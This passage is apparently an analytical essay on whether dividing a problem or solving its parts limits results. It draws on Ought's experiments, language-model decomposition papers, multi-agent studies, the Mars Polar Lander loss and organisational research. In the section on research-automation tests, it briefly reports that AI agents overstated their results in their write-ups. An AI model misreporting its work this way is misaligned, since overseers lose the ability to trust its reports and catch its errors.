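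A more serious problem is that Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data. For each depth, it picked the values that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%. With two other settings it tried for depth 2, precision fell to 60%, and with one of them accuracy fell to 55%. The results were this sensitive to the settings because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for claims the experts had written to be false.

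### Where the verdicts went wrong

Ought reviewed the wrong verdicts at depth 2 by hand, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. The procedure had accepted nine false claims (false positives) and rejected 12 true ones (false negatives). In eight of the nine false positives, the judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence.

One such claim was about a film that China had banned. It was that the reviewer was glad that the film's political statement had spread around the world despite the ban. The author of the tree gave four subclaims:

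- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

None of the four subclaims establishes what the reviewer was excited to see spread, though together they seem to support the main claim. The reviewer was excited to see the film's artistic treatment of history spread, not its politics. All four subclaims can therefore be true while the main claim is false, which makes this a decomposition error.

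However, a solver could have detected this error. A judge of the top step could see the main claim and all four subclaims, and could have noticed without the review that the last subclaim leaves open the reason for the excitement. Checking the split was this judge's subtask, so the wrong verdict came from both a flawed split and faulty work on the subtask. The rules made the problem worse, because the second expert could object only by quoting the review, and no quotation could point out a gap in somebody else's argument.

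In another case the judges had much less chance of reaching the right verdict. The claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a 200-character quotation. Ought noted that, in general, a claim can be more than 60% likely given a short quotation and less than 10% likely given the whole text. A judge who sees only the quotation and answers 60% has done the subtask well, even though the verdict is wrong.

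Neither example shows how often people divide problems badly, because the experts were building trees for claims they believed to be false. A false claim cannot follow from true subclaims by sound steps, so each of these trees had to contain a false subclaim or a gap. The false positives show that judges accepted some trees despite such flaws.

The false negatives are more informative on this point, because the expert was trying to support a true claim. In eight of the 12, a mistake by the tree's author contributed substantially. Ought's list of causes shows that six of these eight trees gave unclear evidence or contained subclaims that were too specific, which are faults in how the author split the argument. In the other two, the author worded the main claim badly, which is a fault in the question and not in the split. So a poorly split argument played a part in half of the false negatives,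 and this is probably the strongest evidence in Ought's work that the split limited the results. But Ought assigned the causes by its own judgement and often listed several for one tree, and a different threshold would have produced a different set of errors.

Six of the 12 also involved evidence too indirect for a small tree. One review described a decent woman called Ruth, who suffers one indignity after another until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole conveys a good opinion of the film, but no single sentence does, so an author who must support each subclaim with short quotations has little to quote. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases better but had not tried them.

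### Was the top-level split the main limit?

Ought's experiments do not show how failures from the top-level split compared with failures from splits further down, and they were poorly suited to finding out. The Relay players had no fixed top-level split to test. The trees in the 2020 experiment had a single layer of subclaims, so there were no lower splits to compare with the top-level one. The Mosaic trees were deep enough for this comparison, but Ought did not sort their failures by level.

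To separate the effect of the split from the effect of the work on the subtasks, an experimenter would have to change one and hold the other fixed. The comparison of depth 1 with depth 2 partly did this, since the claims stayed the same while the way of dividing the evidence changed, but the judges also had different amounts to read. Ought's data might allow another partial test. The experts recorded how likely they thought each subclaim was, so an analyst could pick out trees whose subclaims were all true and whose main claim was false, and check how often the judges of the top step noticed. This would measure how well people detect a flawed split when they can see all of it, but not how often flawed splits arise in honest work, because some of the trees were built to support falsehoods.

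Whoever wrote a claim also wrote its tree, and was instructed to choose claims that suited two levels. These writers were all Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment. Ought did not expect the results to apply to a broad range of claims. It was also cautious about its earlier work. In 2018 it described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and suspected that its sessions had not yet reached the difficult part. Stuhlmüller said the early experiments were meant to get feedback on the set-up, "not to gather object-level data".

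A cleaner experiment would give the same questions to comparable groups under four conditions. Each group would use either its own split or one written by somebody who knows the whole problem, and either its own answers to the subtasks or correct ones given to it. If correct answers helped much more than a better split, the main limit would be the work on the subtasks, and if they helped much less, it would be the split. This experiment is hard to run with people, who differ in skill and cannot forget a question before trying it again under another split. A language model can attempt each question afresh under every split. Ought later studied decomposition with language models, which Stuhlmüller called the natural continuation of the work with people.

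## In language-model systems, does the split or the subtask work limit results?

Most failures come from the split in some language-model systems and from the subtask work in others. A simple calculation shows why the main source of failure can differ even between systems that use the same model.

### A model of the two losses

Suppose a system succeeds only if its split is sound and its solvers get all n subtasks right. Let q be the chance that the split is sound and p the chance of solving each subtask. If these events are independent, then:

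P(success) = q × pⁿ

The table uses q = 0.8 and p = 0.99.

| Subtasks (n) | All subtasks right (pⁿ) | Success (q × pⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 72% |
| 22 | 80% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 29% |

With ten subtasks, the split causes more failures than the subtask work. The split is unsound 20% of the time, while at least one subtask goes wrong about 10% of the time. The two rates are equal at about 22 subtasks. With a hundred, at least one subtask goes wrong 63% of the time, and a perfect split would raise the success rate only from 29% to 37%.

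Repeating each subtask can shift the main limit on results from the subtask work to the split. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that relies on redundancy and consensus instead of more capable agents. Suppose three copies of a model attempt each subtask and the system takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent and each copy is right with probability p, the chance that at least two are right is 3p² − 2p³, which is 0.9997 when p is 0.99. With a hundred subtasks, this raises the success rate from 29% to 78%. More voting can't raise it past 80%, because every copy works from the same split and voting doesn't change q, the chance that the split is right.

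Voting doesn't always remove the losses from subtask errors, because copies of one model often make the same mistakes. If every copy fails on one subtask in 200, voting cannot raise p above 0.995, and a task with a hundred subtasks succeeds at most 48% of the time.

Large problems also need more than one split. If each of the 111 splits in the earlier example is sound with probability 0.99, all of them are sound only 32.8% of the time, and a perfect top-level split would raise this to just 33.1%. The top-level split is the main limit only if it is much more likely to be unsound than the splits below it. That may be true of a problem nobody has divided before, but the claim needs evidence.

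The formula has separate terms for q, p and n, but the choice of split affects all three. Suppose one plan is sound 95% of the time and has ten subtasks, each of which solvers get right 95% of the time. It succeeds 57% of the time. Another plan is sound only 85% of the time but has 50 simpler subtasks, each of which solvers get right 99.5% of the time. It succeeds 66% of the time, even though it is more likely to contain a decomposition error. A new split can therefore improve results by making the subtasks easier, without correcting any flaw in the old one. Many of the experiments below measure only the combined effect of q, p and n.

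### Early evidence that the split limits results

The observation most often quoted as evidence that the split limits results comes from *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022). In their method, a model first lists simpler subproblems and then solves them in order, with its earlier answers in view. They tested it with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The model solved 62.4% of them, compared with 60.9% when it wrote out its reasoning without listing subproblems first. The gain was larger on problems that take at least five steps, from 39.1% to 45.2%, but the method did slightly worse on two-step problems.

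Zhou and colleagues then wrote decompositions by hand for problems the model had failed, and found that it could eventually solve almost all of them, though they gave no count. In *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?*, Patel and colleagues (2022) had people rewrite a wider range of hard questions as series of simpler ones. Language models then answered more of the hard questions correctly.

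These results show that a good decomposition helps, but it may help by containing part of the solution. For example, one training problem in *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning* (Juneja, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) has 15 boots on a field, three of which belong to Jake. Peter takes four at random, and the task is to find the chance that none of the four is Jake's.

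One subquestion asks for the probability of choosing one of the 12 boots that Jake does not own. Another asks about the second, third and fourth boots. A solver who reads these no longer has to subtract 3 from 15, or to think of taking the boots one at a time. All that remains is the arithmetic:

12/15 × 11/14 × 10/13 × 9/12 = 33/91

The language model that wrote these subquestions was given the worked solution. A person who writes a decomposition for a problem the solver failed has a similar advantage, and may also know where the solver went wrong and choose a subquestion that avoids the mistake. Zhou and colleagues did not find their observation surprising because, in their view, someone who has broken a mathematics problem into parts they can solve has essentially solved it. The observation therefore shows that the human decomposition supplied something the model lacked, but not that the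 model's own splits were unsound.

Juneja and colleagues ran a more controlled test by using separate models to write the subquestions and answer them. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model to write subquestions for a larger model from the GPT-3.5 family. On the AQuA set of algebra problems, the larger model scored 41.6% without subquestions, 45.4% with subquestions from GPT-3.5 itself and 54.5% with those from the smaller model. The solver was the same in each case, so the differences in score came from the subquestions.

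They also compared training the writer of the subquestions with training the solver. With the 13-billion-parameter model as solver, the AQuA score was 17.7% with no training, 19.4% after training the solver, and 22.0% after training a separate copy to write subquestions. This suggests that the split limited results more than the subtask work did, but even with the trained subquestion writer, the solver failed on 78% of the problems.

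The trained writer also had the advantage of seeing the solver's first attempt before choosing the subquestions, so it could act partly as a critic. This made little difference on AQuA, where the larger solver scored 53.2% even when the writer did not see its attempt. On multiple-choice physics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, the solver scored 33.3% alone, 55.6% with subquestions based on its first attempt and only 20.8% with subquestions written without it. The benefit on the physics questions seems to have come more from correcting mistakes than from dividing the problem.

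### Early evidence that the subtask work limits results

Zhou and colleagues also reported a task in which the subtask work, rather than the split, limited results. The model had to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine" gives "ke". It divided every list correctly but got the final answer right for only 74% of 12-word lists. Most of the errors came from dropping or adding a letter during the joining. For example, after working out "dte" correctly, the model failed to add the "w" from "blew". Cutting a list into shorter lists is easy, but splitting a word problem may require thinking of a quantity that the question never mentions.

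Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *Decomposed Prompting*. One model wrote the subquestions, and a separate prompt with its own examples handled each kind of subtask. When the task was to join the third letters of several names, the only mistakes they found were in solving the subtasks. In one case, the solver had a correctly numbered list of the letters in "Nancy" but still gave the third letter as "c".

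They saw much the same on questions about invented films and awards. One question was which awards had gone to films written by people born in 1933. The split was correct, but a solver found only two of the three films by one of the writers, so the final answer missed an award. However, the researchers had written examples by hand to show the model how to divide each type of question, so we should expect few errors in the splits.

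Liang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Textualized Agent-Style Reasoning for Complex Tasks by Multiple Round LLM Generation*, sorted the errors of GPT-3.5 on six sets of questions. They counted a wrong choice or description of the next step as a fault in the split, and wrong evidence or a wrong result as a fault in the subtask work. Faults in the split almost never occurred in questions that tested everyday knowledge or required connecting several facts. They were more common in arithmetic, but still less common than faults in the subtask work, which were mostly miscalculations and wrongly recalled facts. The model chose each step after getting the results of the previous ones, so it did not have to plan every step correctly in advance.

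One of the arithmetic sets was GSM8K, where Zhou and colleagues had found that better decompositions could fix almost every failure. The models were different, but both results could be true even of a single model. Suppose a solver has to work out the price of seven tickets at $12.50 with a 20% discount, and gets it wrong. An analyst would record an error in the subtask, but a person could also correct it by asking first for the full price, $87.50, and then for 80% of that, $70. The split would then seem to have been the problem, although the original split was sound and only gave the solver too much to do at once. Many failures can be fixed either by improving the solver or by changing the split, so showing that one fix works does not show that the other would fail.

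### A perfect split with an 11% success rate

*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) shows how far subtask errors alone can lower results. In its experiment, Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, divided a problem, divided the parts again if necessary, solved the smallest parts and merged the answers. When the model divided or solved a part, it was given only that part and not the larger problem it came from, much as in factored cognition.

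One task was to take the letter at a given position in each word of a list and join the letters. The test used 100 lists of each length. The table shows how often each kind of step was correct when the model's examples came from other kinds of task.

| Words in list | Splits | Subtasks | Merges | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| 20 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 71% |
| 50 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 42% |
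| 90 | 100% | 90% | 81% | 11% |

With 90 words, the model always split the list correctly but got the whole task right only 11% of the time. The overall rate is so low because the success rates for single steps, 90% for a subtask and 81% for a merge, are multiplied together many times. A tree with eight subtasks and seven merges, for example, would succeed with probability 0.90⁸ × 0.81⁷, or about 10%. When the examples came from the task itself, the success rate at 90 words rose to 45%. That was the only one of the 12 settings in which any splits were wrong, and 94% of them were right.

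Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also worked out when splitting is worthwhile. In their formula, the success rate is the chance of a correct split, times the chance of a correct merge, times the chance of getting each part right. No factor can exceed 1, so splitting can beat a direct attempt only if the model is more likely to split and merge correctly than to solve the whole problem directly. If it solves the whole problem 90% of the time and splits and merges correctly 85% of the time, splitting lowers the success rate even if every part is solved correctly. In the experiment, splitting did not help with short lists. With examples from other tasks, it began to help somewhere between 10 and 20 words.

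The model could sometimes recover from a bad split. In another task, it had to replace each word in a list with its length and then reverse the list. Occasionally it wrote a subtask such as "reverse the following list" without including the list, so the subtask could not be solved. The model was given the larger problem again when it merged the answers, and it sometimes detected the omission and solved the problem directly. This recovery works only when the problem is small enough for the merging step to solve alone. A missing list is also much easier to detect than a false domain assumption.

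This is strong evidence against the general claim that the split is usually the bottleneck. It applies less to problems where a good split is hard to find, because a list of words can be cut at any point and the answers will still fit together. The researchers noted that some problems, especially in the natural sciences, are hard to decompose.

### Teams of agents

Many AI systems now consist of several agents that use tools and exchange messages. In some, a lead agent divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. A flaw in the lead agent's plan can affect all the other agents' work, so these systems seem like a good place to look for decomposition errors.

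Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven frameworks for building teams of agents across more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. The conference version adds more than 1,600 annotated records of agents at work. From 150 of these records, the researchers developed a list of 14 kinds of failure, grouped into problems with the system's design, problems between agents, and failures to check results. They concluded that better models alone would not remove all of these failures, because a badly organised team can fail even if its members are capable.

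Organisation covers much more than the split, including how agents communicate, what they remember and how they decide when to stop. The result therefore doesn't show that the split matters most, although people sometimes take it as evidence of that. None of the 14 categories is specifically for a plan that leaves out a necessary subtask or relies on a false assumption. One category, disobeying the task specification, is a fault of the solver and can occur even when the instruction was good.

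The same failure can also fit a category for the split or one for the subtask work. In the earlier example, the two programmers' instructions did not specify whether the day or the month comes first in a date. That omission is a decomposition error, but an annotator might choose the listed category for failing to ask for clarification, because the record of the agents' work would mainly show that neither agent asked.

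Counting failures also does not show which ones matter. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same categories to compare successful and failed runs by agents that diagnose problems. Agents often repeated steps in both kinds of run, so repetition explains little about why runs fail. Incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong result, was much more common in failed runs.

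Better verification could help with either kind of loss, depending on what the agent checks against. An agent that compares a result with its subtask's instructions can catch a mistake in the work, which raises p, but it will approve a correct answer to the wrong question. To catch a flaw in the split, it has to compare the combined result with the original goal.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares ways of organising agents under more controlled conditions, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same across 260 configurations and six sets of tasks. It tests a single agent and four kinds of team, in which the agents work independently, report to a central agent, coordinate among themselves or use a mixture of these arrangements. The best arrangement depended on the structure of the task, and a poor match lowered performance.

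This shows that the way agents work together can limit results independently of how capable they are. But the researchers varied the pattern of coordination, and lead agents in the same position in a team can still write very different plans. More capable models also did better under all five arrangements, but they may plan better, do the subtasks better or both, so this improvement does not separate q from p either.

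Using different models for the lead agent and the workers comes closer to separating the effect of the split from that of the subtask work. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and copies of the cheaper, weaker Claude Sonnet 4 as workers. On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, this system did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent.

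The team processed far more text than the single agent, so the result doesn't show that planning was the important part. On a different test, which required agents to find obscure facts online, Anthropic found that the amount of text processed accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. To measure the value of the strong planner, one would have to replace it with Sonnet 4 and keep the workers and the budget the same. Replacing the workers with Opus 4 under the same lead agent would measure the value of stronger subtask work.

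Anthropic described some clearly flawed splits. Early versions of its lead agent gave workers short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage." One worker then studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Each worker's topic was a reasonable reading of the instruction, and only someone who compared their work could see the overlap and the gaps. Anthropic dealt with this by having the lead agent give each worker a clear objective, an answer format, guidance on sources and tools, and task boundaries. Better workers would probably not have solved the problem, because it was in the split, but it was easy to correct once people looked at several workers' activity together.

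### Sensible steps towards the wrong result

An agent working alone also divides its task, because it has to choose one smaller goal after another. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI, a company that produces training data, studied how these smaller goals go wrong.

In one example, an agent has to review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which ones to renew or cancel. To compare the contracts, the agent converts every price to a monthly cost, which is sensible but hides the fact that one annual contract renews automatically next week. In another version, the agent builds a list of subscriptions from the finance department's workbook. The list is accurate and consistent, but it omits software that some employees paid for with their own cards, because the workbook doesn't record those purchases. This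 failure fits the definition of a false domain assumption, since the plan works only if the workbook contains all the subscriptions.

Comparable mistakes occurred in actual runs. One task was to calculate how often a click on a shop's homepage led to a visit to the store. The agent decided to divide clicks by store visits instead of the reverse, got rates above 100%, noted that this was strange and carried on. In another task, an agent had to compare a library's history books with other records. It read only part of a spreadsheet, listed 44 books and checked that this list was in order. A more thoroughly trained version of the same model confirmed that the full catalogue had 347 history authors before continuing.

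Unlike the isolated solvers in factored cognition, these agents had the original task and could compare each smaller goal with it. One of them even had a clear warning in the strange conversion rates. A solver with the wider context can therefore notice a flaw, but only if it uses that context.

Ritchie and colleagues trained an open-weight model on 363 long office tasks, none of which involved programming. Its success rate rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on unseen office tasks and from 20.5% to 26.3% on a test of realistic software repairs. The share of software runs in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. These gains could come from better goals, better information gathering, more faithful attention to requirements or better checking, and the experiment did not separate these causes.

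The detailed cases cannot show how common each problem is. Ritchie and colleagues analysed the 103 tasks that the model failed before the training and passed afterwards, so they left out failures that the training did not fix. They used another language model to trace each failure to its origin, then compared its reports with the records. One failure can have several causes, and the earliest visible mistake may not be the one that mattered most.

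Their reconstruction of one successful office task gives an idea of how much planning such work requires. They identified 53 goals on ten levels. The agent could carry out 29 of them directly, and the other 24 had to be broken down. If each division were sound 99% of the time and the agent completed each of the 29 smallest goals 99% of the time, all the divisions would be sound in 79% of attempts and all the smallest goals would succeed in 75%. Unsound divisions would therefore affect almost as many attempts as failures on the smallest goals, and the top-level split would be only one of the 24 divisions that could be unsound.

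### Tests on whole research projects

School problems and office tasks usually have a known answer. In research, people may not know beforehand which questions to ask, so finding the split could be much harder relative to the rest of the work. Two tests from 2026 examined AI agents on this kind of research.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two research questions whose human answers had not yet been published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The agents may have done the individual jobs well but divided the research badly, or they may have chosen a good plan and then drawn the wrong conclusions from their experiments. The test can't show which, because it covered only two projects and had no version in which the agents received a plan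 from the original researchers.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, set a more measurable task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Agents had to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

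A score of this kind shows how far the agents fell short, but not where they went wrong. An agent could get 2% because it never thought of the right approach, tested the right idea badly, or misread a promising result. Overstated reports make the cause harder to identify, since whoever combines the results may believe that a line of work succeeded when it did not. The overstatement would be an error in the subtask work, but it could lead to a bad decision about how to divide the next stage.

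Epoch AI found that two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better than the earlier ones but still did not fully solve the task. Knowing the method is a little like receiving a good decomposition, so their shortfall suggests that execution also limited the results. But the newer models also differed from the earlier ones in general ability. A cleaner test would give the human method to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and measure how much of the improvement they could reproduce.

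## What do engineering failures and human organisations show?

Accident investigators can study one failure in more depth than a test score allows, using the requirements, code and test records that preceded it.

### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA launched Mars Polar Lander in January 1999 to study the climate near the planet's south pole. On 3 December the spacecraft turned to enter the atmosphere and its signal stopped, as planned, but never resumed. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, appointed a review board. The board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives the probable cause as the descent engines shutting down too early.

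The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. Each of its three legs therefore had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and treated two consecutive positive readings from any one leg as a landing. But the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while the lander was still on its parachute, and the jolt could make a sensor briefly signal contact.

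The requirements for the whole spacecraft covered this danger in one clause, which barred the software from using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40). Another clause required the software to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, because sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused trouble on other missions. When engineers turned these system requirements into software requirements, they copied everything except the clause about not using the data. JPL points out that even the original clause didn't mention the faulty sensors and false signals it was meant to protect against, so a programmer who read it would not have learned what the danger was.

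The programmers prevented the engines from stopping above 40 metres, but the software stored any earlier detection of a landing in a flag, and nothing cleared the flag afterwards. The table follows one leg whose false signal lasted for two readings.

| Moment | Sensor reading | Stored flag | Sensor health | Shutdown allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | no contact | false | good | no |
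| Legs unfold | contact | true | good | no |
| A second later | no contact | true | good | no |
| Lander reaches 40 m | no contact | true | good | yes |

The engines stop when the flag is true, the sensor is healthy and shutdown is allowed, so they stop in the last row. The software tested the sensors at 40 metres, but the false signal had ended about a minute earlier and the sensor passed. The lander would have been falling at about 13 metres per second at that height. With Martian gravity of 3.7 m/s² and no thrust, it would have hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4. One line of code to reset the flag would have prevented this, and engineers added that line to the next lander's software.

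### Why the tests missed it

Engineers tested the software against its written requirements, so the tests also omitted the missing clause. The clause was absent from the list of requirements for testing the complete system too. Engineers did test a sensor that was permanently stuck on, and the software correctly ignored it. That gave them some confidence, but nobody tested a signal that came and went.

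Some of the mechanical engineers had seen such signals, which appeared in a test of the legs on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later, a group reviewed the touchdown code without considering the signals, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. JPL suspected that the mechanical engineers had not passed on their results in time and the software engineers had not explained how the code used the sensors. This resembles what Halpern and Moses called distributed knowledge, because someone who knew both the test results and the code could have worked out that the engines would stop early.

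In June 1998, engineers ran a test that could have exposed the flaw without anyone having to deduce it. They unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but a mistake in a wiring drawing had left the sensors wrongly connected, so the software received no signal. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but nobody unfolded the legs again.

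Another chance to find the flaw came shortly before the landing. NASA had just lost a sister spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, and JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to list the ways the landing could fail. Their list included a premature touchdown signal. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, described how the software was meant to work and how engineers had tested it, and the experts were satisfied. The flaw was discovered only when an engineer testing the next lander pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, released it, and was surprised to see the engines shut down before the landing.

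### How certain the investigators were

The board had "little doubt" about the cause but could not confirm it, because the project had saved money by not having the lander transmit data during its descent. The board relied instead on tests of the legs. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produces two positive readings, one of less than 10 never does, and anything in between depends on the timing. In two tests on the next lander, at Martian temperatures, the signals from the three legs lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. One leg in the first test and two in the second would have stopped the engines. JPL considered it almost certain that at least one leg had sent a long enough signal on Mars. Such a signal would have destroyed the lander only if the lander was still working when it reached 40 metres. The board found six other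 causes plausible, including loss of control during the descent and a landing site too rough to survive.

If the board was right, the accident was largely a decomposition error. The written software requirements asked for two consecutive readings from a good sensor but didn't say that both had to come after the lander reached 40 metres. The code seems to have met those requirements, so following them more carefully would not have saved the lander. JPL does call the fault a software error, and a more cautious programmer might have cleared the flag anyway. The top-level plan, which divided the landing between a parachute, engines, legs and software, was workable, and the 40-metre condition was lost several levels further down.

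### When a sound split goes out of date

The lander's software requirements were flawed before anyone wrote the code. A division of work can also succeed for years and then fail because the product changes. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) examines why established firms sometimes fail to copy what looks like a minor improvement. It distinguishes knowledge of how each part of a product works (component knowledge) from knowledge of how the parts fit together (architectural knowledge).

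Their example is a firm that makes ceiling fans. It might have one group for the blades and another for the motor, which meet every week because the two parts affect each other. Over time, each group also learns which facts about the others' work it can ignore. The control designers, for example, need to know the motor's power but not what it is made of. These habits save time as long as the design stays the same. If the firm starts making portable fans, the parts are much the same, but the weight of the housing may now affect how the blade performs. The groups still hold their old meetings, but they may be discussing the wrong things.

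Henderson and Clark tested the idea by studying makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that help print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. They collected cost and sales data for every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. Four times, a new kind of machine changed how familiar parts worked together, and each time another firm replaced the market leader.

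Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. These machines press a patterned mask against the wafer, which can damage both. A proximity aligner holds the mask slightly above the wafer, so the mechanism that sets the gap has to be very accurate. Kasper's proximity aligner used a slightly modified version of the mechanism from its contact aligners, where it hardly affects the result. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed wafer processing errors, which had caused most of the problems with its earlier machines. Canon then brought out a proximity aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism. Kasper's engineers judged it by the standards they used for their own machines and called it a copy. By 1986, Canon had made 67% of all sales of proximity aligners and Kasper 8%.

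Another firm, GCA, organised its engineers by component. It made 55% of first-generation sales of a later machine, the stepper. Nikon then changed how the optical system fitted with the rest of the machine, and few people at GCA were responsible for understanding such connections. GCA made 12% of second-generation sales and Nikon made 70%, although that generation was still new when the data ended.

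These cases show how a division of labour can keep capable engineers from noticing a change, but not how often this happens. Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples, and the people they interviewed knew which firms had won. Kasper also had trouble with manufacturing and frequent changes of top management.

The advice that planners should write down their assumptions works only for assumptions they know they are making. In the 1970s, a carmaker used its traditional methods to design a bonnet in a new, thinner steel, and in tests the bonnet vibrated with the engine. The methods had always worked with the old steel, but nobody knew quite why, so the engineers could not have listed the assumption that failed.

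### Departments that stop too early

Firms can also get stuck because of who has the authority to change what. In *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003) compared three kinds of firm in a computer simulation. The first makes all decisions centrally, the second leaves them to two independent divisions, and the third starts with two divisions and later reunites them. When decisions affected each other widely, the third did best in the long run.

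*Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions* (Rivkin and Siggelkow, 2006) describes a similar simulation that makes the reason easier to see. A firm faces eight yes-or-no decisions, with 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. Each decision contributes a random amount between 0 and 1 that depends on all eight decisions, and the firm's performance is the average of the eight contributions. In every round, managers consider a few options that each change one decision. A united firm accepts a change only if the average of all eight contributions rises. In a divided firm, each of two departments controls four decisions and accepts a change if the average of its own four contributions rises.

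Suppose a change by the first department would lower its average from 0.6 to 0.5 and raise the second department's from 0.4 to 0.7. The firm's average would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. The first department refuses because its result would get worse, and the second cannot make the change itself. If neither department can find another change that it wants, the firm stays where it is. Rivkin and Siggelkow call this a sticking point. It resembles the person-by-person optimal choices of team theory, except that here each department has its own reward.

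A united firm can also get stuck, because it stops when no single change improves the whole, even if two changes made together would. The united firm improved faster at first, but over 200 rounds the divided firm did better on average. Its departments kept upsetting each other's arrangements, so it tried more combinations before it settled. The best results came from a firm that was divided for 50 rounds and united for the rest. Dividing the firm moved it away from poor combinations, and uniting it then allowed improvements that a single department would have refused. These averages come from 1,000 randomly generated problems.

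Temporary division does not always help. When the decisions did not affect each other, all three firms found the best combination, and the divided firm found it sooner because its departments worked in parallel. When a firm started only a few changes away from the best combination, a period of division led it away from that combination, and staying united was better. Siggelkow and Levinthal also found that dividing first lowers performance in the short run, and that the best length for the divided phase tends to increase as the decisions interact more.

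A simulation of this kind can't show what happens when a plan leaves something out, because all eight decisions are known from the start, somebody is responsible for each, and the managers can't discover a ninth. The results therefore apply only to interactions between known parts of a problem. They suggest that a team should change how it divides the work as it goes, instead of trying to choose the right division at the beginning.

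### When nobody mentions the decisive fact

The departments in the simulation pursued separate goals and did not discuss their choices. Experiments in psychology show that people can fail to combine what they know even when they share a goal and can talk freely. In a hidden-profile task, each member of a group holds part of the information needed to find the best option. Suppose four people have to choose between candidate A, who has eight strengths, and candidate B, who has four. Everyone knows all four of B's strengths, but each person knows only two of A's, with no overlap. Each person therefore sees B ahead by four to two, although together they know enough to see that A is ahead by eight to four.

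Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of students to choose a student president in a task of this kind. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that the best candidate looked worse to each member, only 18% did. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of 3,189 groups and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. Groups also spent much more of their discussion on facts that everyone already had than on facts that only some members had.

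Chance explains part of this. If each person mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, while a fact only one person knows comes up 30% of the time. Shared facts are therefore more likely to come up even if nobody prefers them. Members may also arrive with a favourite option and see little reason to look for evidence against it.

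Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave similar tasks to language models in HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 problems. Teams of agents that each had only part of the information were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all of it. Newer models may do better, but the gap shows that letting agents talk to each other does not make them pool what they know.

In these experiments, everyone knows the whole question and the group has all the facts it needs. The groups fail when members combine their information, so the failure is closer to a recombination error than to a flaw in the split. But a manager who relies on discussion to reveal a bad split needs the same skill that these groups lacked. And the person most likely to know the decisive fact was absent from the review of the lander's touchdown code.

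### Where divided work succeeds

Most divided work does not fail the way Mars Polar Lander did. Car factories divide assembly among many stations whose workers need to know little about each other's jobs, and programmers routinely build on software written by people they have never met. Anyone who claims that dividing work generally hides fatal errors has to explain these successes.

One reason decompositions work is that somebody has already found out how the parts affect each other. Early cars had petrol, electric or steam engines, and drivers steered them with wheels or tillers. Henderson and Clark note that once the industry had settled on a standard design, engineers stopped reconsidering the choice of engine for every new model and concentrated on improving the parts. Kasper benefited from the same kind of stability before it failed. Between 1968 and 1973, it reduced the smallest feature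 its contact aligners could print from 15 microns to five.

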